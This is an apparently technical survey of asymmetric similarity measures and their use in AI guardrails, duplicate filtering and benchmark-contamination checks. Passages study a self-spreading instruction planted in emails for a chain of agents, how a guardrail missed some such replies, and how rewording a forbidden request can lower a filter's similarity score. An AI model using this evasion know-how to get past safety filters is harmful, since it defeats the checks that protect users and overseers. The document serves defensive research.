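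BLEU and METEOR are already directed. BLEU is based on the share of the reply's word runs that also occur in the source, with a penalty if the reply is shorter than the source. METEOR gives most weight to the share of the source's words that occur in the reply. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and its usual balanced form is symmetric. Suppose a 100-word reply quotes a 20-word email in full and otherwise has no words in common with it:

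| Measure | Email as source, reply as candidate | Roles swapped |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| METEOR | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Xiao set up a chain of three agents to test whether an instruction had really spread. The planted instruction told each agent to do a harmless sum with a ticket number and to pass the instruction on. A reply from the first agent counted as carrying the instruction only if both later agents did the sum correctly. Each later agent got a new ticket number, so it couldn't get the sum right by copying an earlier answer. This test doesn't depend on how much text the replies share.

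Xiao ran 72 versions of the attack on each of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Nineteen of Luna's replies passed the instruction on, and none of Sol's did. DonkeyRail missed 8 of the 19. One reply that both later agents obeyed scored only 0.013.

The guardrail also checked 192 legitimate replies from each model, and flagged 70 of Luna's and 98 of Sol's. Nearly all the false alerts were on tasks where the user had asked for copying:

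| Task (48 replies per model) | Luna replies flagged | Sol replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a message | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase an email | 2 | 2 |
| Quote an email | 37 | 48 |
| Reuse an email as a template | 31 | 48 |

Luna often failed to copy the whole text, but DonkeyRail flagged all 30 quotation and template replies in which Luna did what the user asked. Blocking every flagged reply would have reduced the number of tasks Luna completed from 122 to 90, and the number Sol completed from 188 to 93. Half of the tasks involved copying, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary email would probably be much lower.

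Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. Xiao chose a stricter threshold that gave no alerts on a separate set of 192 legitimate replies. On the test replies, which used new request templates and email formats, it caught only 1 of the 19 harmful replies and still flagged 15 of Luna's 192 legitimate replies and 69 of Sol's.

In its original evaluation, DonkeyRail ranked a harmful text above a harmless one 99.8% of the time, but the harmful texts were exactly those containing a fixed phrase. None of Luna's replies contained that phrase. Across two of Xiao's experiments, the score ranked a reply that spread the instruction above a legitimate one only 53% of the time. Xiao also proves that a score can rank cases perfectly by a stand-in label with no guarantee that it ranks them well by the behaviour itself. If the stand-in label is always wrong, for instance, the same score ranks every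 harmful case below every harmless one.

The experiment covers only one harmless action and one chain of agents, and all 19 harmful replies came from one model. It is still good evidence that directed measures aren't enough by themselves. A high METEOR score correctly shows that the reply contains the email, but not whether the user asked for a quotation or an attacker planted the text.

### The same transcript with different permissions

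In the quotation tasks, the user's request gave permission to copy. DonkeyRail doesn't read the request, so a guardrail that did could avoid many of these false alerts. Xiao's second argument is about cases where even the full transcript isn't enough to judge the reply.

Suppose an assistant sends a colleague's contact details to someone who asked for them. Company policy may allow this for one recipient and forbid it for another, while the request, the stored contact and the reply are identical down to the last character. A guardrail that sees only these texts gets the same input in both cases. If it follows a fixed rule, it makes the same decision both times and is wrong once. If it decides at random and allows the reply with probability p, its expected accuracy over the two cases is

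½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

A better model can't improve on this, because the missing fact isn't in the text. Xiao illustrated the point with 64 such pairs. A rule that didn't use the policy got 64 of the 128 decisions right, and one that used it got all 128. Since Xiao built the pairs to differ only in the policy, these results follow from the proof and don't measure how often such cases occur in practice.

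This is the same difficulty as with the nurse and the would-be murderer, though it is easier to fix. A guardrail can't check a stranger's intentions, but a company usually knows its own policy and the recipient's access rights, and can pass them to the guardrail.

### A fast first layer

Despite these errors, there is a good case for running a similarity filter before a slower check. Reflex-Guard took about 50 to 70 milliseconds with its better classifiers, compared with a reported 255 for Llama Guard 2, a language model that classifies prompts. The Llama Guard 2 figure comes from earlier work, so the hardware may differ. If a filter takes 53 milliseconds and sends 10% of prompts to a judge that takes 255, the average time per prompt is 53 + 0.1 × 255 ≈ 79 milliseconds. A small filter can also run on a company's own machines, so private prompts don't have to go to an outside service.

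Stored examples are also easy to change. Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on a policy revision that changed the correct labels of 10,000 out of 50,000 posts. After they updated the labels of the stored cases, average recall was 82.8%, compared with 83.9% before the revision. A fine-tuned model dropped from 76.6% to 65.6%. CaseLaw had the benefit of the new labels, which moderators had to supply, but it needed no retraining.

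The judge checks only the prompts that the filter flags, so it can't catch harmful prompts that the filter misses. If the filter flags 95% of harmful prompts and the judge correctly identifies 95% of those, together they catch only about 90%. The filter therefore needs a lower threshold than it would on its own, and the judge can clear the extra false alarms.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest letting the filter decide clear cases and sending only borderline ones to a judge or a person. This saves time but catches the filter's mistakes only if they fall near the threshold. The disguised attacks averaged a probability of 0.05 against a threshold of 0.25, and the reply that scored 0.013 in Xiao's test was even further from DonkeyRail's threshold of 0.5. Skipping the check because of a low score is therefore risky when a mistake could do serious harm, though a high score is still a good reason to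 look more closely at a prompt or reply. The judge also needs the user's request and any policy that applies, because it would miss the same problems as the filter if it saw only the two texts.

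## Directed scores: sets, regions and learned distances

A developer can make a similarity score depend on the order of the two items in several ways. Some scores compare sets of words and need no training. Others represent each item as a region that can lie inside another, or compare ordinary embeddings with a different formula. These newer methods can match texts that share few words, but researchers have hardly tested them in safety tools.

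### Tversky's ratio with adjustable weights

Programmers know Tversky's ratio model as the Tversky index. If every feature counts equally, it is

S(a,b) = |A∩B| / (|A∩B| + α|A−B| + β|B−A|)

where the bars mean "the number of features in". It needs no training, only a choice of α and β. The two list-flattening instructions from earlier share three words. The short one has one word of its own and the long one has six, which gives these scores:

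| Weights | Short to long | Long to short |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 1 (Jaccard) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 (Dice) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| α = 1, β = 0 (containment) | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Containment ignores the document's length, so a very long document may score high because it contains most of a short question's words by chance. Setting β slightly above zero can help. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, a 40-feature question that appears in full scores 0.96 against a 200-feature page and 0.67 against a 2,000-feature one.

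Searching by a Tversky index is no harder than searching by containment. For two sets of known sizes, any Tversky index and Jaccard similarity both rise with the number of shared features. The method Zhu and colleagues used for containment, which groups stored sets by size and gives each group its own Jaccard threshold, therefore works for other Tversky weights too.

A developer can also learn the weights from examples. In *Learning Tversky Similarity*, Rahnama and Hüllermeier (2020) gave every feature its own weight and adjusted these weights, along with α and β, to fit pairs labelled similar or dissimilar. Their penalty is 1 minus the score for a similar pair, and zero for a dissimilar pair until its score passes a limit. They suggest that an art historian would find a copy more similar to the original painting than the original to the copy. But in their experiments, two images counted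 as similar if they belonged to the same class, such as "horse" or "forest road". A pair labelled this way has the same label in either order, so they set α = β and never tested a directed version.

To learn a direction, the tool needs pairs whose label changes when the two items swap places, such as the general and one-level flattening tasks. Every trained method in this section depends on such pairs, which are scarce.

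### Tversky's formula in a neural network

A score based on shared words is useless when two texts describe the same task in different words. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) uses features that a network learns instead of words. Each item and each feature is a list of numbers. To find out whether an item has a feature, the network multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If this inner product is positive, the item has the feature, and its size is the feature's strength.

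Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the items are a = (2, −1) and b = (1, 3). Item a has only the first feature, with strength 2. Item b has the first with strength 1 and the second with strength 3. One way to measure a shared feature is to multiply its two strengths, here 2 × 1 = 2. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the contrast model gives

a to b: 2 − 0.8×0 − 0.2×3 = 1.4

b to a: 2 − 0.8×3 − 0.2×0 = −0.4

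Measured this way, the whole score is an inner product of two longer lists, with three numbers per feature. The developer can compute one list for each stored item in advance and use an ordinary vector index.

Doumbouya and colleagues used the formula to compare inputs with learned prototypes inside existing networks. They replaced the last layer of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and tested the modified network on recognising bird species. With the rest of the network frozen, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 44.9%, although the new layer also had more parameters. When they trained the whole network from its existing weights, accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 83.7%.

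They also tried it in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When they trained the model from scratch with the same embeddings for input and output, the best Tversky version had 35% fewer parameters than the original and a perplexity of 125.9 instead of 136.0 (lower is better). They chose that version from dozens of settings by its score on the same validation text. When they started from OpenAI's released weights instead, the original had the lower perplexity, 20.0 compared with 20.5, even though the Tversky version had 20% more parameters.

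The trained networks gave α a higher value than β, as Tversky's focusing hypothesis predicts for people. But none of the experiments tested whether one item covers another. Training can also be unreliable. On a toy problem with four possible inputs, it led to a correct solution in 53% of runs with the best way of measuring shared and distinctive features, but in only 23% with the way that lets searching require little compute.

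### From clouds to boxes

A point has no size, so one point can't contain another. Gaussian embeddings, from 2014, replace the point with a bell-shaped cloud, which is wide for a broad concept and narrow for a specific one. A common way to compare two clouds is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one approximates the other and depends on the order in which they are compared. For two one-dimensional clouds with the same centre and widths of 1 and 3, the divergence is 0.65 from narrow to wide and 2.90 from wide to narrow.

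Order embeddings, from 2016, still represent items as points but compare them coordinate by coordinate. An item counts as a special case of another if it is at least as large in every coordinate. With dog = (3, 5) and animal = (1, 4), a dog counts as a kind of animal. The reverse claim falls short by 2 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, so its penalty is 2² + 1² = 5.

Box embeddings, from 2018, give each item a centre and a width in every dimension. *TaxoBell* (2026), a method for adding new terms to a taxonomy, distinguishes three cases: one box encloses the other, they partly overlap, or they are disjoint. The directed score is the share of one box that lies inside the other:

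p(b|a) = Vol(a∩b) / Vol(a)

Suppose box a is 2 wide and 1 high, and box b is 5 wide and 2 high, so their volumes are 2 and 10. If all but a strip 0.2 wide of a lies inside b, the overlap is 1.8. Then

p(b|a) = 1.8/2 = 0.9

p(a|b) = 1.8/10 = 0.18

This is containment again, measured by volume instead of by counting features. If the boxes represent meaning, two texts with no words in common could match.

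Thresholds for boxes need care because the fractions of overlap multiply across dimensions. If 95% of a's width lies inside b in each of 100 dimensions, p(b|a) is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, even though a is nearly inside b. Training is also difficult when two boxes are far apart. Their overlap is zero and stays zero after a small move, so the training procedure gets no signal about which way to move them. Gumbel boxes, a common remedy, have blurred edges, so even distant boxes overlap slightly.

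### Prompt2Box

The most relevant test of boxes is *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), which aims to find the kinds of prompt on which language models do badly. Ordinary embeddings place "write a romantic story" close to a much more demanding version of the same request, so one hard prompt can make a model look bad at the whole topic.

They started from an existing embedding model and added two small networks, one for the centre of the box and one for its widths. This increased the number of parameters by about 2%. The training set had 203,138 examples:

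- 50,000 prompts with their responses, to teach which texts are related.
- 50,000 examples from MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for entailment.
- 50,000 from real chatbot prompts that GPT-4.1 had rewritten in more and more general forms.
- 50,000 that combine one writing goal with different sets of conditions.
- 3,138 that link the related-text data to the rewritten prompts.

The main test used 688 prompts from FollowBench, which groups prompts by task and adds conditions step by step. Given one prompt, the model had to retrieve a more demanding one from the same group. The other tests were SURI, where the model had to pick which of a few prompts entails another, and STS-B, which compares scores with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are.

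| Model | FollowBench | SURI | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.738 | 0.868 | 0.760 |
| Ordinary vectors | 0.640 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| Hyperbolic model | 0.659 | 0.978 | 0.820 |
| Cosine times difference in length | 0.012 | 0.950 | 0.757 |

Boxes scored highest on FollowBench, about eight points above the hyperbolic model and ten above ordinary vectors. When Bhuiya and colleagues left out all entailment data, boxes still outscored vectors by 0.687 to 0.627, so the box representation itself seems to help. But boxes did worse on ordinary similarity, where cosine did best.

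The score in the last row, the cosine multiplied by the difference in length, was very accurate on SURI and almost always wrong on FollowBench. This is probably because an unrelated item with an extreme length can get the highest score. A cosine of 0.2 times a difference of 10 is 2, which is higher than a cosine of 0.9 times a difference of 1. SURI offers only a few options at a time, so such items rarely affect the result. A matching tool has to search the whole collection, so a directed score should be tested that way.

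### Which box should be smaller?

Bhuiya and colleagues say that one prompt entails another if every valid answer to the first is also a valid answer to the second. An adventure story about a robot is still an adventure story, so the box for "write an adventure story about a robot" should lie inside the box for "write an adventure story".

For a contamination check, this is close to the definition of subsumption. If the training task is to flatten lists of any depth, a program that solves it also solves the one-level exercise, so p(exercise | training task) should be near 1. This means the any-depth task must have the smaller box, even though most people would call it the more general task. An encoder that learned from rewrites such as "adventure story" to "story" might give it the larger box and reverse the score. A developer should test for this with a few dozen pairs of tasks before trusting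 the direction of the score.

A guardrail that checks prompts against a list of harmful requests should use p(stored request | prompt). Suppose a user asks for the same forbidden recipe as a stored request, but wants it as a rhyming poem in a pirate's voice. The extra conditions shrink the prompt's box but should leave it inside the stored request's box, so the score should stay high while cosine similarity falls. A guardrail that checks prompts against a list of approved questions should use the reverse, p(prompt | stored question).

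Boxes could also help with the chemical safety entry, which had the same cosine with the bleach question at (4, 3) and the harmful request at (4, −3). A box that is wide in the first dimension, the topic, and covers only negative values in the second, the purpose, would contain the harmful request and exclude the bleach question. But the encoder has to learn that shape, and a box labelled only "chemical safety" would probably contain both.

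All this is untested. Bhuiya and colleagues list prompt safety among their ideas for future work. People may also disagree about the correct direction. Four annotators judged which of two prompts was more specific, or whether they were equally specific. On average, any two annotators agreed only 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In many pairs, the two prompts were about different tasks, which makes their specificity hard to compare.

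### Hyperbolic space and a filter that uses it

Hyperbolic embeddings suit hierarchies because hyperbolic space has exponentially more room further from the centre, just as a tree has more branches further from its trunk. Broad concepts usually go near the centre and specific ones further out. Hyperbolic distance is symmetric, so a directed score has to add something. The hyperbolic model in the table, for example, also compares how far the two items are from the centre.

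This geometry has at least reached a safety filter. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an encoder for images and text that learns from matched safe and unsafe pairs. Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, used it to screen prompts for image generators and image search. Their filter, HyPE, measures how far a prompt is from the centre and flags it if the distance is greater than a learned radius R. To find R, they minimised

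½R² + (1/nν) Σ max(0, dᵢ − R)

where dᵢ is the distance of the i-th of n harmless training prompts and ν controls how many of them may fall outside. The radius is the only number they had to train. They report that HyPE consistently outperformed earlier detectors across six datasets.

HyPE scores each prompt on its own, so it can't determine whether a prompt covers a stored request. It also treats harm as a departure from normal prompts, so a harmless but unusual prompt could fall outside the radius.

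### Subspaces and the cost of searching

Many region methods make search difficult, because vector indexes are built for inner products and the overlap of two boxes isn't one. A developer can use cosine to find a shortlist and compare boxes only within it, but this will miss any covering item that the cosine search didn't return.

Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2025), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, avoid this by representing each item as a subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. Broad concepts get more dimensions. Their inclusion score is the overlap of two subspaces divided by the number of dimensions of one of them:

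inclusion of i in j = Tr(PᵢPⱼ) / Tr(Pᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the matrix that projects any point onto subspace i, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If "dog" is a line within the plane for "animal", the overlap is 1. The inclusion of dog in animal is 1/1 = 1, and the inclusion of animal in dog is 1/2.

The overlap is an inner product if each matrix is written out as one long list, so standard search software works. Moreira and colleagues report that retrieval was nearly eight times as fast as with a hyperbolic baseline. The matrices take a lot of storage, since one for 100 dimensions has 10,000 numbers, but the researchers found they could compress them considerably.

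Another test covered entailment between sentences when the second sentence contained a negation. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, ordinary vectors scored 49–69% and subspaces scored over 90%, without special training on negation. This could matter for guardrails, which can confuse "withhold the drug" with "administer the drug", but the test used ordinary sentences rather than instructions or attacks.

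### Keeping the length of one vector

Cosine ignores the lengths of both vectors. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, by Xincan Feng and Taro Watanabe, tests what happens when a search tool keeps one of them. For a query q and a document d at an angle θ, the options are

QNorm(q, d) = |d| cos θ

DNorm(q, d) = |q| cos θ

QNorm removes only the query's length, and DNorm removes only the document's. The tutorial chunk and the exercise from the first worked example have lengths 5 and 10 and a cosine of 0.96. QNorm gives 10 × 0.96 = 9.6 when the chunk is the query and 5 × 0.96 = 4.8 when the exercise is the query. If a model scales all its embeddings to length 1, as OpenAI's models do, both scores equal the cosine.

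Feng and Watanabe call a task functionally symmetric if its training and scoring together treat the two sides as interchangeable. Rating how alike two sentences are is symmetric in this sense, and so is matching images to captions when training runs in both directions, even though the two inputs differ in kind. They predicted that cosine would suit symmetric tasks and that keeping a vector's length in the score would help with others, such as search. The prediction broadly held for all six kinds of task they examined. On sentence similarity, one model's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.788 with cosine to about 0.4 with either one-sided score.

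For search, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Model and benchmark | Cosine | QNorm | DNorm | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, BRIGHT | 7.4 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| Contriever, BEIR | 41.0 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 43.5 |
| Qwen, BRIGHT | 10.4 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, BEIR | 42.6 | 29.7 | 42.7 | 15.4 |

(The scores run from 0 to 100. BRIGHT has questions that take reasoning to match with a document, and BEIR is a broad collection of search tasks. The researchers trained each model on about 82,000 examples.)

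Contriever, a model already trained for search, gained a lot from QNorm, while Qwen, a general language model, did far worse with it. Even for Contriever, the benefit has little to do with asymmetry, because the plain inner product, which is symmetric and keeps the lengths of both the query and document vectors, scored 12.5 on BRIGHT, almost as high as QNorm. The two formulas rank documents identically for any one query, so they differ only in how they affect training.

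DNorm likewise ranks documents in the same order as cosine, because it multiplies every document's cosine by the same number, the length of the query vector. Its advantage comes from training, where longer query vectors have more influence. With a fixed threshold, though, the cosine a document needs depends on the query vector's length. A threshold of 4 requires a cosine of 0.8 when that length is 5, but only 0.4 when it is 10.

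The researchers suggest choosing between QNorm and DNorm with a measure of how balanced the training problem is, computed before training. This measure picked the better option for all three models, but the margins were tiny (3.83 against 3.84 for Contriever), and choosing at random would be right for all three one time in eight.

One-sided normalization is a poor test of whether one text covers another, though it adds no computation at search time. Swapping two texts changes the score by the ratio of their vector lengths, regardless of how the texts are related. These lengths are like the prominence values in Johannesson's model of human ratings. Each belongs to a single item, so it can't be used to tell whether that item covers a particular other one.

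### Separate projections for source and target

A more flexible approach transforms an embedding differently depending on its role, as the query and document modes of some embedding models already do. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) used these modes to match written survey answers with statements for the points on a rating scale. Embedding the answers as queries and the statements as documents widened the spread of cosines from about 0.05 to 0.15. That makes the points easier to tell apart, but it doesn't show that the direction is meaningful.

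Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Aware Neural Convex Divergence Heads for Asymmetric Representation Learning*, train the two roles on pairs with a known direction. They build on the Bregman divergence, which starts from a bowl-shaped function φ:

D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ∇φ(y)·(x − y)

D(x, y) is the gap, at x, between the bowl-shaped graph of φ and the straight line (or flat surface) that touches it at y. It is never negative, and a smaller value means a better match. With φ(x) = x⁴, D(1, 2) = 17 and D(2, 1) = 11, so order matters. With φ(x) = x², D is (x − y)², which is symmetric.

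A divergence that can be asymmetric won't necessarily learn the right direction. On HyperLex, a set of word pairs such as celery and food, the plain version preferred the correct order only 39% of the time, worse than guessing. The researchers therefore apply one learned projection to the source and another to the target before computing the divergence:

D(Pₛx, Pₜy)

With separate projections for source and target, even φ(x) = x², whose divergence is symmetric, gives a directed score. If the source projection doubles a number and the target projection leaves it unchanged, the divergence from 1 to 2 is (2 − 2)² = 0, and from 2 to 1 it is (4 − 1)² = 9. If both projections were the same, the two results would be equal. On HyperLex, a shared projection did about as badly as the plain divergence, while separate projections did much better.

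Training uses two penalties. One applies if a true pair doesn't score clearly better than the same source with a random target, and the other if the true order doesn't score clearly better than the reverse. The embeddings stay fixed, so a developer can add this step to an existing model. The table shows how often each method preferred the correct order:

| Data | Plain Bregman | With separate projections | Ordinary neural network | Order embeddings |
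|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperLex (words) | 38.8% | 90.2% | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| WordNet (words) | 79.1% | 83.8% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| SICK (sentences) | 56.5% | 64.5% | 66.6% | not reported |
| SNLI (sentences) | 65.3% | 82.8% | 87.3% | not reported |
| Gene Ontology (biology terms) | 91.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 95.2% |

Separate projections helped on every dataset, but an ordinary network that takes both embeddings as input did slightly better on all five. The case for the Bregman version is that its scores behave more like distances and are easier to inspect. For celery and food, the divergence is 0.16 in the correct direction and 1.93 in the other. The Bregman version is also easier to search with, because its formula expands into a term that depends only on x, a term that depends only on y, and an inner product. A vector index can therefore rank the stored items, while the ordinary network has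 to process every pair separately.

The HyperLex result may be less reliable than it looks. In a second set of runs, which compared different kinds of projection, the same design got 73% instead of 90%, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. A model can also get the order right just by learning that "food" is usually the broader word in a pair, whether or not it has learned that celery is a food.

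The method did poorly on a large set of citations, where the source is the citing paper and the target is the cited one. It identified the correct order 55.3% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the plain divergence. It also ranked true citations above random ones less reliably than cosine, which can't detect direction (87.3% against 92.5%). Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the task needs better input embeddings. A simpler explanation for the poor direction score is that papers cite older papers, and embeddings of their content may contain too little information about their dates for any formula to recover the direction.

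With separate projections, a text may also get a poor score against an exact copy of itself, because the copy goes through the other projection. A safety tool that uses this method should check for exact copies first.

### Confusion as a measure of similarity

Tversky used people's mistakes with briefly shown letters as evidence about similarity, and a classifier's mistakes can serve the same purpose. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, train a simple classifier to name a word from its embedding in a sentence. To find how similar "burgundy" is to "red", they give the classifier an embedding of "burgundy" and read off the probability it assigns to "red":

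sim(red, burgundy) = p(red | embedding of burgundy)

The score is directed. For example, the classifier is more likely to mistake "cat" for "animal" than "animal" for "cat". The score's correlations with three sets of human similarity ratings were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.44, compared with 0.59, 0.54 and 0.39 for cosine. However, those sets give each pair a single rating, so they don't test whether the direction is right.

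The developer chooses the possible answers, so the comparison can focus on one respect, such as colour. But the probabilities must add up to 1, which causes the same vote-splitting as in Tversky's experiment with Austria and Sweden. If a guardrail stores two near-copies of a harmful request, each might get a probability of about 0.5, and a threshold of 0.6 would miss a prompt that matches both. The developer also has to retrain the classifier to add a stored example. The method therefore suits a short, stable list of categories better than a growing collection of cases.

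### Matching scores to the four uses

Containment is the sensible starting point when the original wording is kept, because it needs no training and its errors are easy to understand. For reworded tasks, a developer could train boxes, subspaces or separate projections on pairs like those Spiesberger and colleagues labelled as subset and superset. Someone would have to check the labels first, because the judge used in that study often missed subset pairs. If the tool only has to score a shortlist, an ordinary network that takes both embeddings as input is a strong baseline, and a model that reads both texts together is another option.

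In the table, "no" marks a score that seems to have no published test for that use.

| Use | Candidate score | Tested for this use? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate filtering | Containment of one document's word runs in another | In part: Zhu and colleagues tested a fast search on database tables, not documents |
| Contamination checks | Containment of the question's word runs in the training text | Yes, but it misses most reworded tasks |
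| Contamination checks | Box or subspace score for the test task given the training task | No |
| Contamination checks | Separate projections for training and test tasks | No |
| Harmful-content matching | Share of each video that matches the other | In part: Meta's competition tested finding the shared segment, not these shares |
| Guardrails that compare prompts | Box or subspace score for the stored request given the prompt | No |
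| Guardrails that compare prompts | Separate projections for the prompt and the stored request | No |
| Guardrails that check replies for copied text | BLEU and METEOR | Yes, with many false alerts when users asked for a quotation |

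## Comparing in a stated respect, and adding a second-stage judge

Tversky's students had to decide for themselves in what respect two countries were alike, and the other countries on the list influenced their answers. A matching tool can't choose the respect itself, so the developer has to specify it. The developer can build it into the score, or use a fast search to propose pairs and then have a slower model, given the tool's purpose, read both texts.

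### One pair, two ratings

*C-STS* (Deshpande, Jimenez et al., 2023) introduced conditional semantic textual similarity, in which people or models rate how similar two sentences are in a stated respect. In one example, one sentence describes a windsurfer skimming the water and the other describes a surfer riding a wave. On a scale from 1 to 5, the pair gets a 5 for "the base of the object", because both people stand on similar boards, but a 1 for "the way the object is propelled", because one uses the wind and the other a wave.

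They treat an ordinary similarity rating as a weighted average of ratings like these:

s(a,b) = w₁s₁(a,b) + w₂s₂(a,b) + …

The weights add up to 1, and each rater chooses them without saying so. A rater who weights the board and the propulsion equally would give the surfers a 3, while one who puts three-quarters of the weight on the board would give them a 4. Stating the condition removes this source of disagreement.

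The same idea applies to the list-flattening exercise, which has one solution that uses a recursive function and another that uses a stack. The two solutions should score high for "the task being solved" and low for "the code". A contamination check could use the first score, and a near-duplicate filter could use the second.

Early results were poor. SimCSE, a sentence embedding model, had a correlation with human ratings of 47.5 (out of 100) on this task, compared with 88 on ordinary similarity. GPT-4 reached 43.6. But many of the ratings were unreliable. *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (Tu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) re-annotated the validation examples and found discrepancies in 55% of them. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) then used language models to correct the conditions and ratings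 in the training and validation sets.

Two newer methods use the cleaned data. In *PoLi-RL* (2025), Song, Zhang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B to read both sentences and the condition together. They first rewarded it for scores close to the human rating, and later also for ranking examples correctly. In *CASE* (2025), Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala instead gave each sentence a separate embedding for each condition. They embed the condition with the sentence as context, subtract the embedding of the condition alone, and pass the result through a small trained network. For two sentences about tennis players, one in an orange dress and one in grey, training lowered the cosine for "color of the dress" from 0.48 to 0.25 and raised it for "name of the game" from 0.62 to 0.97.

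| Model | Reads the sentences | Original labels | Cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, shown a few examples | Together | 43.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, shown a few examples | Together | 37.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with PoLi-RL | Together | 48.2 | 76.1 |
| SimCSE, trained on the task | Separately | 47.5 | 79.5 |
| CASE | Separately | not reported | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, trained on the task | Separately | not reported | 79.9 |

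Models that embed the sentences separately did about as well as a model that reads them together, though the cleaned test sets aren't all identical, so small differences mean little. But the separate models need a new set of embeddings for every new condition. For a million texts and 20 conditions, that is 20 million embeddings.

Stating a condition doesn't make similarity asymmetric. Each pair in the dataset has one rating per condition, whichever sentence comes first, and CASE compares its embeddings with ordinary cosine similarity. Under the condition "the task being solved", the general flattening task and the one-level exercise would still get the same score in both orders.

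### Extracting the relevant passages first

Long documents make it harder to isolate one respect, because most of the text has nothing to do with it. Hossain, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity*, describe a method called AspectSim that removes the irrelevant text first:

1. A language model extracts the sentences in each document that concern a stated aspect.
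2. An embedding model embeds the two extracts.
3. The cosine between them is the score for that aspect.

They tested it on about 26,000 examples from news, political articles, medical studies, peer reviews and hotel reviews. GPT-4o chose the aspects and labelled how similar each pair was. Two of the researchers checked a tenth of the examples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with each other was 0.905 when they judged the documents on a given aspect and 0.502 when they judged them as a whole.

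The cosine between whole documents correlated only 0.21–0.24 with GPT-4o's labels. That comparison is a little unfair, because each pair has only one such cosine but can have different labels for different aspects. With the best open models, extracting first raised the correlation to almost 0.60. Asking the same kind of model directly for a score usually gave less than 0.35. The choice of embedding model made little difference.

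Extraction is also the weak point. Even the better models picked the right sentence in both documents only 38–40% of the time, and accuracy dropped sharply in documents of more than 100 sentences. When one document didn't mention the aspect, the largest models correctly extracted nothing in about three-quarters of cases, and the smallest in under a quarter. In the remaining cases, the tool computes a cosine from irrelevant text. A harmful passage that the extractor misses has no effect on the score, so a guardrail should also embed the full text in chunks.

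### Subtracting what a third text shares

Benchmark questions often share a template, which can make unrelated questions look alike. Albayrakoglu (2026), in *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)*, proposes removing shared material before comparing. The method works on sets of words. It compares a target T with a reference text R after removing the words that R shares with a third text C:

SCS(T, R | C) = |R′ ∩ T′| / √(|R′| × |T′|)

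R′ and T′ are R and T without the words that R and C have in common. Without the subtraction, this formula is the ordinary cosine for sets of words.

Suppose the target is a benchmark exercise, and the other two texts are training items:

- T = {write, python, function, flatten, nested, list}
- R = {write, python, function, flatten, nested, array}
- C = {write, python, function, sort, long, list}

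T shares five words with R and four with C, so the ordinary scores are 5/6 = 0.83 and 4/6 = 0.67. R and C share "write", "python" and "function". Removing these leaves three words in each set. T′ then shares "flatten" and "nested" with R′, for a score of 2/3 = 0.67. If R and C swap roles, only "list" matches, and the score is 1/3 = 0.33. The template made the sorting exercise look almost as close as the flattening one, and the subtraction corrects this.

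The asymmetry shows which of two training items shares more with the target, beyond what the items share with each other, but not whether either item covers the target. The choice of the third text also matters. If the training data contains two copies of a leaked question and one serves as C for the other, the subtraction removes every word of R and the score is undefined. A developer would do better to subtract a fixed template than another training item.

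The only demonstration so far is synthetic, with sets of single letters in place of documents. The subtraction broke a tie between the two leading sources, which had both scored 0.375, though Albayrakoglu describes the result as a reversal at the top of the ranking. He recommends using the scores only to rank texts, which rules out a fixed threshold. Because the method compares words, it would treat "array" and "list" as unrelated.

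### Do embedding models follow instructions?

Many recent embedding models accept an instruction with the query, such as "retrieve the paragraph that answers this question". A developer could state the respect there and need no extra machinery, but much of the instruction often has little effect on the embedding. When Zhang and colleagues gave four of these models the condition as an instruction, without further training, the correlation with the cleaned ratings was between 4 and 22.

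Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, tried about 50 instructions on eight models. On a set of science questions, a string of random letters was among the best instructions for one of the strongest models. They suspected standard tests hide the problem because the collection contains only plausible answers, so a model can do well just by finding text on the same topic.

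To check, they added a paraphrase of every question to the collection. A model that follows the instruction should skip the paraphrase and return the answer. These are the results for the small model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs:

| | Right answer ranked first | Right answer in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no paraphrases | 72.4% | 91.8% |
| Original model, paraphrases added | 1.4% | 77.8% |
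| Retrained model, paraphrases added | 47.0% | 89.0% |

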